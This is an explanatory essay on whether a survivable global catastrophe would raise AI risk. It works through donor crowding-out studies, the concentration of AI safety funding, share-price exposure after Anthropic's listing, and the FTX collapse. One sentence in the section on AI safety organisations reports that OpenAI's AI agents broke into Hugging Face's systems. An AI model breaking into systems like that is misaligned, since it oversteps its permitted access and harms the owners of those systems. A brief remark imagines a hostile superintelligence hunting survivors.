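# How a global catastrophe would affect AI safety organisations and long-term risk from AI

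## The question and the background it needs

Suppose a donor who cares most about humanity's long-run future is deciding whether to give $1 million to a group that works to prevent nuclear war or to one that works on AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. The donor thinks advanced AI is the larger danger. But the alignment group relies on a big-city office, a payroll and a handful of backers, and it could lose all of them in a nuclear war. So the donor asks whether giving to the nuclear group would also reduce the risk from AI.

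Real donors face this choice. Longview Philanthropy, which advises very rich donors, runs both a Frontier AI Fund and a Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest about AI safety funders.

The donor needs to know how the war would change AI risk, the probability that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe. The war's differential risk is AI risk if the war happens minus AI risk if it does not. If the differential risk is well above zero, money spent on preventing the war also reduces AI risk. If it is zero, the case for funding the nuclear group depends on the group's other benefits. It could also be negative. A war that wrecked the world's chip factories might delay AI long enough for people to make it safer, in which case preventing the war would leave AI risk higher, even though it would spare people the war's other harms.

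### Catastrophe, setback, existential catastrophe

A global catastrophe is a disaster that does severe damage worldwide but that humanity survives. The 1918 influenza pandemic, for example, killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people, or 3–5% of the world's population (Nick Beckstead, *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks*, GiveWell, 2015).

A setback is a loss of technology, industry or institutions that sets civilisation back by years or centuries. Industrial civilisation has never had one on a world scale, so the examples are imaginary. In *Longtermist Consequences of a New Dark Age?*, a question on the forum LessWrong, engineered germs bring down civilisation this decade but leave enough immune people for the species to survive. Many states collapse, and AI, along with much else, regresses for decades. A global catastrophe need not cause a setback. The Second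 World War killed 40 to 85 million people, and the resulting Cold War sped up work on rockets and computers (Stephen Clare, writing as poppinfresh, 2022, *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*).

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines existential risk in nearly these words in *Existential Risk* (2013). A disease that killed everyone would qualify, and so would a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, even if billions of people lived under it.

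Writers use the term "global catastrophic risk" differently. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), an early survey by a large American funder, applied it to anything that could change humanity's long-term path for the worse, from a dramatic slowdown in the growth of living standards to extinction. Others use it only for disasters that humanity survives. Harm to the distant future is part of Open Philanthropy's definition, but anyone using the narrower one has to show that a disaster would cause such harm. Most of the dispute about the donor's choice is over whether it would.

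### Why survivable disasters have ranked low

People who give great weight to the very long-term future have mostly considered survivable disasters far less bad than extinction. They usually start from a 1984 thought experiment by Derek Parfit, which Open Philanthropy reprints. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to disagree. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so nearly all of human history may lie ahead, and the survivors of the first war could still have that future.

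That reasoning needs a premise about recovery. Bostrom had included one in his definitions in *Existential Risks* (2002), which divides global risks into "endurable" ones, where people can recover from the damage or find ways to cope, and "terminal" ones. If humanity always recovers, a collapse that set it back a thousand years would use up one millionth of a billion-year future. If every future year also counts equally, preventing that collapse for certain is worth as much as cutting the probability of extinction by one in a million.

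Beckstead, who worked on these risks at Open Philanthropy, accepted the weight on the far future but disputed the premise about recovery. He distinguished level 1 events, which kill hundreds of millions of people and disrupt civilisation, from level 2 events, which end the human species. He argued that for almost every source of danger, level 1 events are much more likely, and that there is some chance, which he called highly uncertain, that civilisation would never fully recover from one. Combining these two probabilities, he guessed that level 1 and level 2 events pose roughly the same range of danger to the long-run future. To use invented numbers, if a level 1 pandemic is 50 times as likely as an extinction-level one, and civilisation fails to recover from one in 50 level 1 pandemics, the two threaten the future equally.

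The answer depends largely on the chance that civilisation would fail to recover, and the evidence on that is thin. Beckstead took the possibility seriously mostly because so little is known. The progress of the last few centuries has no parallel, and historians disagree about what caused it. David Christian told him that some very general features of industrialisation were bound to come once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge down the generations, but Joel Mokyr told him that without a peculiar scientific culture in Europe, nobody would have built computers or nuclear reactors. There is also no useful precedent. The world wars and the 1918 influenza each killed about 5% of humanity or less, and the Black Death, which killed far more, came before the rapid progress began. Colin Rust, a commenter on the post, added that historians usually think the Black Death helped the surviving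 peasants of Western Europe by raising wages and weakening feudal ties. These gaps make it hard to put the chance of permanent failure at zero, but the evidence does not show whether it is one in five or one in five thousand. Beckstead himself thought recovery significantly more likely than not.

He made one partial exception, for AI. With pandemics, nuclear weapons or geomagnetic storms, he saw no clear case for focusing on extinction alone. With advanced AI, he thought extinction might be about as likely as a lesser disaster, such as a state using powerful AI to upset the balance of power. If so, the first factor in the multiplication above would no longer be large. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already given a reason to treat AI separately. People in bunkers with stored food could outlast a war or a virus, but a hostile superintelligence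 could search for them.

The exception covers only disasters that AI causes. It doesn't address whether a war or a plague could make an AI disaster more likely by changing who builds the technology and under what conditions. Beckstead thought it could, and that the risk from a misaligned superintelligence would rise significantly if less capable scientists built it for an authoritarian regime in a violent world.

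A donor still cannot tell from a total of this kind where the next dollar does the most good. Carl Shulman, then a researcher on catastrophic risk, made that point in a comment on Beckstead's post. He agreed that the two levels often pose similar total danger, but suspected that institutions neglect the extinction-level versions, which would leave better opportunities there. Beckstead replied that both looked about equally neglected to him.

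### AI safety organisations and what they run on

An AI safety organisation is a research group, policy group or funder whose main purpose is to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, is one of the better-known research groups. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Policy groups draft rules, advise officials and try to get governments to agree with one another.

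Private donors supply much of the money. The largest by far is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Manifund puts Coefficient Giving's grants to AI safety at $409 million in 2025 and expects about $1 billion in 2026, compared with $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation and $200 million from Longview. A single grant can fund a whole organisation. Stan describes Redwood as running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and Manifund mentions a grant of more than $70 million over two years. Governments also provide funding. For instance, the UK AI Security Institute has a fund of over £27 million for alignment research, whose backers include several companies and charities.

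These groups need people as well as money, and apparently they need people who can start new projects. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is an open call for founders of new AI safety projects, with funding that, according to Manifund, ranges from $200,000 for a first attempt to more than $200 million for a large one. A funder that advertises for founders with that much on offer probably has more money than founders to give it to. Researchers also need computing power to run experiments. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, office space and computing at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, and gives priority to projects whose members will be there in person. The field is geographically concentrated in other ways too. All 15 jobs that the OpenAI Foundation was advertising in November 2026 were in San Francisco.

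Access is the hardest of these needs to replace. An outside group cannot investigate an accident at an AI company unless the company lets it in, and a policy group cannot influence a government that has stopped talking to it. Donors cannot buy this access directly, because it depends on trust between particular people and on companies and ministries having time for outside groups.

### Four routes from a catastrophe to AI risk

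A catastrophe that never touched an AI system could change AI risk in four ways.

1. It could leave AI safety organisations with fewer resources, by wiping out donors' fortunes, cutting off computing power or killing researchers.
2. It could divert the resources that remain, as donors, staff and officials turn to relief, rebuilding or preventing a repeat.
3. It could slow capability research, the work that makes AI systems more powerful, by more or by less than it slows safety research.
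4. It could change the politics and values of the people who build and govern AI, for instance by destroying trust between states or by bringing harsher governments to power.

Clare calls something that works in this way an existential risk factor, meaning that it raises or lowers several other existential risks, regardless of the harm it does directly. Clare argues that tension between great powers can do this even without war, by making it harder for them to cooperate and speeding up the development of military AI. Jim Terry, in a comment on Beckstead's post, suggested a more direct chain of events, in which one country suffers a catastrophic biological attack and another builds military AI to defend itself.

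The routes differ in how large a disaster they require. An earthquake or a regional war is enough to redirect donations. To change the pace of AI research worldwide, a disaster would probably have to destroy chip factories, power grids or much of the workforce, and at that scale even the direction of the effect is uncertain. This uncertainty is the subject of the LessWrong question about designer germs, which asks whether the collapse saved humanity from an AI that would have wiped it out, or only delayed that end by a century or so.

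### Two answers to the donor

One answer is that preventing disasters protects the capacity to deal with AI. Handling advanced AI well requires donors with money to spare, experienced researchers, companies that let outsiders in and governments that still talk to each other. A large war could destroy within weeks most of what took years to build. Whoever came out strongest might go back to building AI, with fewer scruples and more enemies, long before anyone had rebuilt the safety work. On this view, money spent preventing the war also protects what donors have already put into AI safety. It would save lives even if the fears about AI turned out to be wrong.

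The opposite answer is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can, is too close for such indirect help to matter. Will MacAskill, a philosopher who writes about the long-run future, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years, and concluded that "AI is the really big thing to focus on". Jurkovic (2026) goes much further in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, arguing that superintelligence may arrive around early 2028 if nobody slows it down, and that most people doing non-technical work in AI safety are pursuing plans unlikely to pay off in the six to twelve months that matter. If policy work on AI is already too slow, a gift to an arms-control group would take even longer to help, and would use money and time that could have gone to work on AI risk.

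Short timelines (forecasts of early AGI) also leave little time for a war to happen first. In 2022 Clare put the chance of a great-power war deadlier than the Second World War at about 10% by 2100. Spread evenly over those 78 years, that is roughly 3 chances in 1,000 for any two-year period. Even a gift that removed the whole danger of such a war would then affect AI risk only in those 3 cases, while a gift to the alignment group could matter in the other 997. The weak point in this estimate is the even spread, since a race between great powers to build AGI first could make the next two years much more dangerous than average.

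## What donors do after a disaster

After a large disaster, relief agencies ask the public for money, including people who already support other causes. If people set aside a fixed sum for charity, every dollar they give to the victims is a dollar less for other charities, so an alignment group could lose donors after a distant earthquake. Economists use the term "crowding out" when giving to one cause falls because giving to another has risen.

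There are reasons to expect donations to disaster relief to reduce donations to other charities. Americans give away about 2% of GDP, and the ratio of donations to income has stayed fairly constant over time. In many laboratory experiments, people who get the chance to give to one charity give less to the others. William MacAskill was among those who argued in 2014 that big fundraising campaigns take money from other charities. But laboratory subjects usually choose between a few charities and give away money the experimenter has just handed them. Several economists have since tested the idea on real donations.

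### Tornadoes and tax returns

Deryugina and Marx (2020), in *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, used deadly tornadoes to study charitable giving. Tornadoes suit this purpose because nobody can predict where one will strike, and it can wreck a town while leaving the rest of the state unharmed. They matched the charitable deductions that households claimed on their tax returns between 2002 and 2017, totalled for each of nearly 27,000 ZIP codes, to the paths of 327 tornadoes that killed at least one person. They compared each ZIP code's giving in years when a tornado killed people elsewhere in the state, more than 20 miles away, with its giving in other years. They also adjusted for local trends and for giving at the time in areas with similar incomes.

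Each death raised giving in those unharmed areas by $2.21 million, with a standard error of $1.09 million and a 95% confidence interval of roughly $0.1 million to $4.3 million. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain. Its sign is less uncertain, and a positive effect is enough to reject the idea that households give a fixed sum, because total giving would not have changed if they had only moved money between charities. These figures come from the August 2020 manuscript of the article published in 2021. Tornadoes in other states generally had no significant effect, even at similar distances.

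Total giving could have risen even if other charities lost money. Households might have sent $2.5 million to the victims and cut $290,000 from their other giving. So Deryugina and Marx also looked at what charities in the donors' own areas reported receiving. The estimated change was positive but not statistically significant.

"Not significantly different from zero" may only mean that the data are too noisy to reveal an effect. In an earlier working paper, from May 2020, Deryugina and Marx therefore estimated an upper bound on the loss to local charities. They divided the change in local charities' receipts by the change in total giving, and repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the states. Fewer than 12% of the resamples showed any loss. At the pessimistic end, the 5th percentile, local charities lost $19 for every $100 by which total giving rose. The victims must therefore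 have received $119, so the loss was 19/119, or 16%, of the relief money. This is the source of the 16% limit on substitution, which does not appear in the main text of the later manuscript.

The bound applies only to charities near the donors. This kind of comparison cannot detect losses at a research group in Berkeley or a policy group in Washington, because such groups raise money from all over the country. It also leaves out religious congregations, which do not have to file the returns, and the roughly 70% of households that do not itemise their deductions. Those households account for only about 16% of what individuals give, but they may have the tightest charity budgets.

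### Disaster appeals and the timing of gifts

Annual tax data cannot show week-to-week changes in giving. *Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2022) used daily records from the Charities Aid Foundation, a British organisation that runs accounts people pay into and then give from. The figures that follow are from the 2017 working paper, which covered 107,559 donors and more than 80,000 charities between June 2009 and July 2014. During those years the Disasters Emergency Committee, which raises money jointly for thirteen large aid agencies, launched six national appeals for disasters and humanitarian crises overseas. Scharf and colleagues compared donations in the 20 weeks after each appeal with donations at other times, adjusting for the season, the day of the week, public holidays and the long-run trend.

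In the first five weeks, gifts to the thirteen agencies ran at nearly five times their usual level, and gifts to all other charities rose by 10%. Gifts to the other charities then fell below their usual level over the next five weeks and were back to normal by about the fifteenth week. Over the full 20 weeks, they changed by less than 1%, which was not statistically different from zero. If all the relief money had come from other charities, gifts to them would have fallen by 4.5%, which is significantly different from the observed change (p < 0.01). Total giving rose by almost 7%.

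The appeals seem to have led people to make some of their other gifts early. Gifts to other charities rose early only among people who gave to the disaster appeals at some point. If other charities had caused this rise by advertising more, people who ignored the appeals should have given more too.

Health charities may be an exception to the average, as gifts to them were 5% lower over the 20 weeks. This might be chance, since six categories of charity were compared, but it is a reason not to assume that no cause loses donations. AI safety was not one of the categories. The evidence also comes from only six appeals and from people who give unusually large amounts. More than half of the account holders are in the top tenth of British donors. This makes them a better guide to AI safety donors than average households would be, although even they typically give only £450 a year.

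Early gifts can cause trouble for a small organisation even if its yearly total doesn't change. Suppose a group receives £10,000 a week from donors like these and spends all of it on salaries. For five weeks after an appeal it receives £11,000 a week, and its manager mistakes this for growth and hires someone. But the extra £5,000 is an advance on later gifts. If gifts fell by the full £5,000 over the next five weeks, income would drop to £9,000 a week just as the payroll went up. A group that had saved the extra money could cover the shortfall. In an interview with the American Economic Association (2022), Sarah Smith, one of the three economists, advised charities to keep up their fundraising after a major appeal. A swing like this would hardly affect an alignment group funded by a two-year grant, but a new one that relies on monthly gifts might have to delay paying people.

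### Political money and competition within AI

Political donations look more vulnerable. *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?* (Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues, 2024) compared gifts to the American Red Cross with political donations recorded by the Federal Election Commission, by county and week. In the six weeks after natural disasters abroad, which prompt Americans to give without making them poorer, Red Cross donations rose by 34.9% and political donations fell by 18.8%. At average levels of giving, political donations fell by 42 cents for each extra dollar given to the Red Cross.

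They found the same pattern in reverse when they looked at campaign advertising. Television markets in the United States have sharp boundaries, so neighbouring counties can see very different numbers of advertisements. Where people saw more of them, they gave more to politics, and 33 cents less to the Red Cross for each extra political dollar.

The direction of these results is more believable than their size. In a March 2021 version of the work, Yildirim and colleagues estimated a 28.9% rise in Red Cross giving and only a 7.4% fall in political giving, so the implied rate of crowding out doubled between drafts. News of a foreign disaster also reaches every American county at once, which leaves no unaffected county for comparison. The estimate therefore depends on the timing of disasters being unrelated to other influences on political giving. In the 2021 version, giving did not change in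 the two weeks before a disaster and ordinary shopping did not fall after one, which supports that assumption. But the study window ends about two months after the disaster, too soon to show whether donors made up the missing gifts later. The British donors shifted their gifts in the opposite order, giving more at first and less later.

This drop in political giving matters more to AI policy groups than to research charities. Gifts to a research charity do not appear in election records, so the tornado and appeal studies are a better guide to them. A policy group that only publishes analysis and advises officials may also be a charity. But a group that wants to get a law passed often needs political money as well, to support candidates or run advertisements, and that is the kind of giving that fell by almost a fifth. Yildirim and colleagues found a similar but noisier pattern for political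 action committees, through which interest groups collect money for campaigns. The loss is worse if it comes in the six weeks before an election, because the group cannot make up that time afterwards, as a laboratory could by postponing an experiment.

AI causes might compete with one another in the same way. Critics of AI safety groups have long argued that talk of extinction takes attention and money from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and disinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about attention in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments, they showed 10,800 people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still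 concerned them more.

That is good evidence about worry, but the participants, unlike donors, did not have to divide a budget. Similar causes may also compete more closely for donations than unrelated ones. A fundraising experiment on Facebook by Maja Adena and Anselm Hager, which Deryugina and Marx cite, found some displacement between related causes, though it was only marginally significant. Total AI safety grants don't show whether this happens among AI causes either. Manifund expected Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants to more than double in 2026, and when a budget grows that quickly, every AI cause can receive more money even while they compete for shares of it.

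### When the donors are hurt too

The studies of tornadoes, British appeals and foreign disasters all concentrate on donors whom the disaster did not harm, because a family that has lost its house may give less for reasons unrelated to competition between charities. A global catastrophe would leave few donors unharmed. The Covid-19 pandemic and the 2008 recession are better precedents in this respect, though it is harder to tell what caused changes in giving during them.

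British output fell by an estimated 19.4% in the second quarter of 2020, yet donations rose. Jaimovich, Smith and Xu (*Do crises increase parochialism?*, 2025) used the annual returns of charities in England and Wales with incomes above £500,000. Compared with the earlier trend, donations rose by 14.9% for charities working regionally, nationally or abroad, and by 28.4% for charities working within a single local authority. Fundraising budgets did not explain the gap. This comparison cannot separate the effect of the pandemic from other changes in 2020, so Jaimovich and colleagues also followed 64,417 holders of Charities Aid Foundation accounts and compared areas with high and low death rates.

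Donors in areas worse hit by the pandemic moved more of their giving to local charities and became less responsive to disasters overseas. Before the pandemic, an appeal raised the chance that a donor would give to one of the aid agencies in a given month by about 1.6 percentage points. After the pandemic began, this effect was 0.29 points smaller in the worse-hit areas than elsewhere. The shift to local charities was strongest in the first year, which suggests that people were reacting to need around them rather than permanently changing their values.

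An AI safety group would count as non-local almost everywhere. If it had followed the average for non-local groups, its donations would have risen during the pandemic while its share of all giving fell. The average may be a poor guide to such an unusual cause, but giving to non-local causes need not fall in a frightening and expensive year.

Adena and Harke (2022), in *COVID-19 and pro-sociality*, ran an experiment that helps to explain why. Over 21 weeks of 2020, they gave about 3,500 people in England £1 each and asked how much of it they wanted to donate to Save the Children. Around half read an appeal with an extra paragraph about the pandemic. This group gave about 5 pence more than the others, who averaged 57 pence, but did not give a larger share than the others to children in Britain rather than abroad. People also gave more when the pandemic was relatively severe where they lived.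 But participants who said the pandemic had damaged their finances or health gave less.

Awareness of a disaster therefore seems to increase giving, while personal loss seems to reduce it. The evidence on awareness is much better, because Adena and Harke assigned the extra paragraph at random, whereas the people who had suffered losses may have differed from the rest in other ways. Because the experiment offered only one charity, it can't show whether the additional pennies would have come out of gifts to another. It does suggest that charities gain from being able to mention the crisis. After a pandemic, a group working on AI and biological weapons could do that honestly, but a group that studies the inner workings of neural networks would struggle to.

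In the 2008 recession, financial losses seem to have outweighed any such awareness. According to a Russell Sage Foundation summary of work by Rob Reich and Christopher Wimer, total American giving fell by 7% after inflation in 2008, one of the largest one-year falls since the late 1960s. But Reich and Wimer saw little sign that people had become less generous, because Americans still gave nearly the same proportion of their money.

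Meer, Miller and Wulfsberg (2017), in *The Great Recession and charitable giving*, used a survey that follows the same families for years and found sharp falls in giving that losses of income and wealth did not explain. They inferred that people's attitudes to giving had changed. Other household figures are consistent with this. The average household's giving fell by $180, or 11%, according to the journalist Emily Haynes. Researchers at the Lilly Family School of Philanthropy, in a study quoted in eJewishPhilanthropy's *Changes to the Giving Landscape*, found that the share of households that gave anything was fairly stable from 2000 to 2006, began to fall in 2008 and had not recovered by the time they wrote.

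The two accounts are compatible if rich households kept giving while many others stopped. Total giving would then hold up fairly well as a proportion of income, even as the number of givers shrank. The recession's effects also lasted far longer than a two-year grant would. In the tax data that Deryugina and Marx used, deductions for donations were relatively low from 2008 to 2013, and lowest in 2009, at $173 billion in 2017 dollars.

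### From tornadoes to a global catastrophe

The tornado result cannot hold at the scale of a global catastrophe. At $2.21 million per death, a disaster that killed 50 million people would bring in about $110 trillion, roughly the world's annual output. Deryugina and Marx found that, even within their sample, the first death raised giving far more than each additional one. The appeals in the British study increased total giving by only about 7%. Donors who can give another 7% without cutting their other gifts may not be able to when the need is a hundred times greater.

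Donors' own losses could matter even more than competition from disaster relief. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group of donors earns $100 million a year and gives away 2% of it, with $100,000 going to disaster relief and $1.9 million to other causes. A war then cuts their income to $70 million. They raise their giving to 3% of income, or $2.1 million, and send a third of that to relief. Their total giving has risen, but other causes now receive $1.4 million, 26% less than before. If the war had not reduced their income, the same percentages would have given those causes $2 million, slightly more than before the war.

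An earthquake abroad or a distant regional war would probably do little lasting harm to AI safety groups that depend on charitable gifts. Some donors might give earlier than planned, and groups that raise political money could lose more. If a catastrophe made the donors themselves poorer, the size of their losses would probably affect their giving more than the number of other appeals for help.

Even this evidence may not apply to the people who pay for most AI safety work. The studies measure averages over thousands of donors, so one person who stops giving makes almost no difference to the result. The tornado study's figures for charities' receipts include grants from foundations but do not separate them from other gifts. AI safety groups get much of their money from a handful of funders, and if one of those stopped giving, the average response of other donors would not make up the loss.

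## How far AI safety funding depends on a few fortunes

One married couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, provides most of the charitable money for AI safety. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, and he and Tuna are the main backers of Coefficient Giving. Manifund surveyed thirteen funders, and the ones with figures for 2025 gave about $566 million that year. Coefficient Giving gave $409 million of that, or 72%.

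The table shows the survey's figures in millions of dollars and shares calculated from them. Many of the figures are best guesses based on public information.

| Funder | 2025 | Share | Expected 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72% | 1,000 | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 200 | 11% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
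| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | 100 | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6% | 64 | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 3% | 40 | 2% |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 3% | 53 | 3% |
| Total | 566 | | 1,852 | |

Coefficient Giving's share for 2025 may be a little too high, because it includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Without that money, the share is 67%. The 2026 share is less certain, because Coefficient Giving has set aside the $1 billion for catastrophic risks of every kind. If $300 million of it went to risks other than AI, the share would be 45%. There is also an error in the other direction, because Coefficient Giving's public list of grants omits some large ones for AI, such as $160 million for the organisation Resolution.

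Several of the thirteen funders rely at least partly on Moskovitz's money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, but Moskovitz joined him in 2026 and is paying $29 million of the $63 million in that year's main round. Both men also put money into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new scheme for pooling donations. BlueDot Impact, one of the five smaller funders, has a three-year grant of $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving. All of these would suffer if Moskovitz lost his money. Astralis is better protected because it draws on more than a dozen donors in several countries and says that none of them dominates.

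Few of these funders would make up for a shortage of money to prevent other disasters. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about 86% of its grant money to AI, 7% to biosecurity, and 0.5% (about $161,000) to other global catastrophic risks. In earlier years, the fund gave a larger share to work on nuclear war.

Governments and companies also pay for safety work, but their spending is harder to add up. In 2023 Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute. AI Forge, an American programme run by the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers universities about $1.5 million each for a year's research on making AI systems easier to understand and control. Nvidia, which designs AI chips, has promised British safety and security researchers five years of computing, which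 it values at $250 million in total.

AI companies' own safety teams may cost more than most of the funders in the table give away, but the companies rarely publish what they spend. For example, a hypothetical company with 100 safety researchers, each costing $1 million a year in pay and computing, would spend $100 million a year, as much as Macroscopic or Astralis. This money depends on the company's revenue and investors rather than on donors, and the company is unlikely to spend it lobbying for a law it opposes.

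### From share prices to grants

People have funded AI safety with money made from AI since the field began. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the field back to a small group of private donors. One of them, Peter Thiel, was the lead donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, introduced him to the founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Thiel became the company's first investor.

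Much of today's money has similar origins. Tallinn was an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. Moskovitz and Tuna also invested early in Anthropic, but they moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). If the nonprofit plans to give that money away, its future grants still depend on Anthropic's value.

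A fall in share prices quickly reduces grants. A foundation that owns shares sells some each year to pay its grantees, and when the price drops, the same number of shares pays for fewer salaries. If the foundation gives away a fixed percentage of its assets, its budget falls in proportion, even if its staff's views on AI haven't changed.

A hypothetical fund of $10 billion grants 5% of its assets a year, or $500 million, all of it to AI safety. It holds 70% of its money in AI-linked shares. A war makes those shares fall by 60%, so $7 billion becomes $2.8 billion and the fund shrinks to $5.8 billion. At 5%, its grants drop to $290 million. The fund then diverts a tenth of that to relief, which leaves $261 million for AI safety.

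Of the $239 million that AI safety groups lose, $210 million comes from the fall in share prices and $29 million from diversion. Studies of donors after disasters mostly measured diversion, so they don't cover the larger risk to a fund like this one. Diversion would be the larger loss only if the fund held less than about 15% of its money in AI shares.

A fall of 60% is plausible. Shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022 without any global catastrophe. But they nearly tripled the following year, so a fund that could wait to sell would have recovered most of its loss.

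Some catastrophes might make these donors richer. The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, fell sharply when Covid-19 spread in early 2020 but ended the year up more than 40%, as people worked and shopped from home. A war over Taiwan would probably have the opposite effect, because Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced chips. AI shares might then fall further than the rest of the market, and the funders in the table would lose more than a typical rich donor.

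### Anthropic's listing

This dependence on share prices may soon be much greater. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that they own about 240 million shares each. The pledges therefore cover about 1.34 billion shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, and lose about $1.34 billion in value for every dollar the share price falls.

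The co-founders have no legal duty to keep these promises. The company's filing calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (quoted in Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The co-founders have not settled when they will give, how much or to whom. But they have one less reason than most founders to keep their shares, because a special share lets them keep control of most shareholder votes after giving nearly everything away.

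Other promised gifts are firmer. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged shares worth roughly $23 billion, and the company will match each share pledged with up to three more. The news site TechCrunch, cited by Canelakes, estimated that the fund, the pledges and the match were together worth $156 billion when the shares traded at about $95. Two trading days later the price was $87.64 and the total was $144 billion. That $12 billion drop was more than six times what the thirteen funders in the table together expect to give in 2026.

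The Public Benefit Fund is especially sensitive to the share price because, as Anthropic describes it, the fund's stake increases as the company grows. The board may add another 2% of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline, which TechCrunch reported to be the $83 offer price. At that price, the fund's shares are worth about $70 billion. If the price reached $124.50 and the board added the full 2%, they would be worth about $148 billion, more than double, ignoring any other new shares. If the price never rose that far, the fund would miss both the extra shares and the gain on those it already had.

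Most of this money may go to causes other than AI safety. AsiaOne reports that global health and animal welfare groups are also hoping for a share. But if AI safety groups received even 1% of the $144 billion each year, they would get $1.4 billion, more than three-quarters of what the thirteen funders expect to give in 2026. The field would then have many more donors, but a fall in one company's shares could hurt most of them at once.

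If a catastrophe came in the next few months, these donors would have had little chance to protect their future gifts by selling shares and buying something safer. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the co-founders may have to wait until November 2027 for some of theirs.

So far, Anthropic's shares have not moved in step with the market. On their first day of trading, they closed 17% above the IPO price while American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Two trading days later, the Nasdaq jumped by about 6% and Anthropic fell by 1.4%. A few days of trading in a newly listed company are weak evidence of how its shares would behave in a crash, when investors tend to sell everything at once.

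AsiaOne reported that high borrowing costs and recent turmoil at Nvidia have led sceptics to question how much money there will be to give away.

Trouble at one AI company could also spread to its suppliers. The chip company Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to lend it money to pay for that equipment and has owned about $1 billion of its shares since November (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). If Anthropic got into trouble, Broadcom could lose a customer's payments, any money it had lent and its investment all at once. A fund that had spread its money between the two companies would therefore be less protected than it seemed.

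### The collapse of FTX

AI safety groups have suddenly lost a major donor before. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, set up the Future Fund in February 2022 to pay for work on humanity's long-run future, including AI safety. The fund planned to give at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million, some of it to causes other than AI safety, such as pandemic preparedness.

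In early November customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, which could not pay them because it had used their deposits elsewhere. The Future Fund's whole team resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. The team warned that the fund probably could not honour many of the grants it had promised. Some people had left other jobs or started new organisations because of the new money, and now had to compete for the funding that remained.

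Grantees who had already received their money also risked losing it, because those running FTX's bankruptcy tried to recover gifts for its creditors. Effective Ventures, then the parent charity of 80,000 Hours, agreed to repay $26.8 million, the amount it had received from FTX in 2022. The bankruptcy lawyers sought records from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, about $6.5 million it had received. The Alignment Research Center decided to return a $1.25 million grant. A small group that had already spent such a grant on salaries would have had to repay it from other funds.

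Other donors filled part of the gap. Within weeks, Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees who had lost their funding, but it also paused most new commitments to work on the long-term future. Moskovitz's fortune had also shrunk that year because Meta's shares fell. Open Philanthropy lifted the pause at the end of January 2023 and set a higher bar for grants. Funding also became more concentrated, since the most important alternative to Open Philanthropy had disappeared.

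Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund announced $21.3 million for the second half of 2023, slightly above the top of its own estimate. This included $9.6 million through Lightspeed Grants, a programme for faster funding. The fund gave $33 million in all of 2023, about a fifth of what the Future Fund had committed in roughly six months, and Tallinn would have given some of the $33 million even if the Future Fund had survived. Emergency money arrived within weeks, but a year later no new donor was giving on close to the scale the Future Fund had planned.

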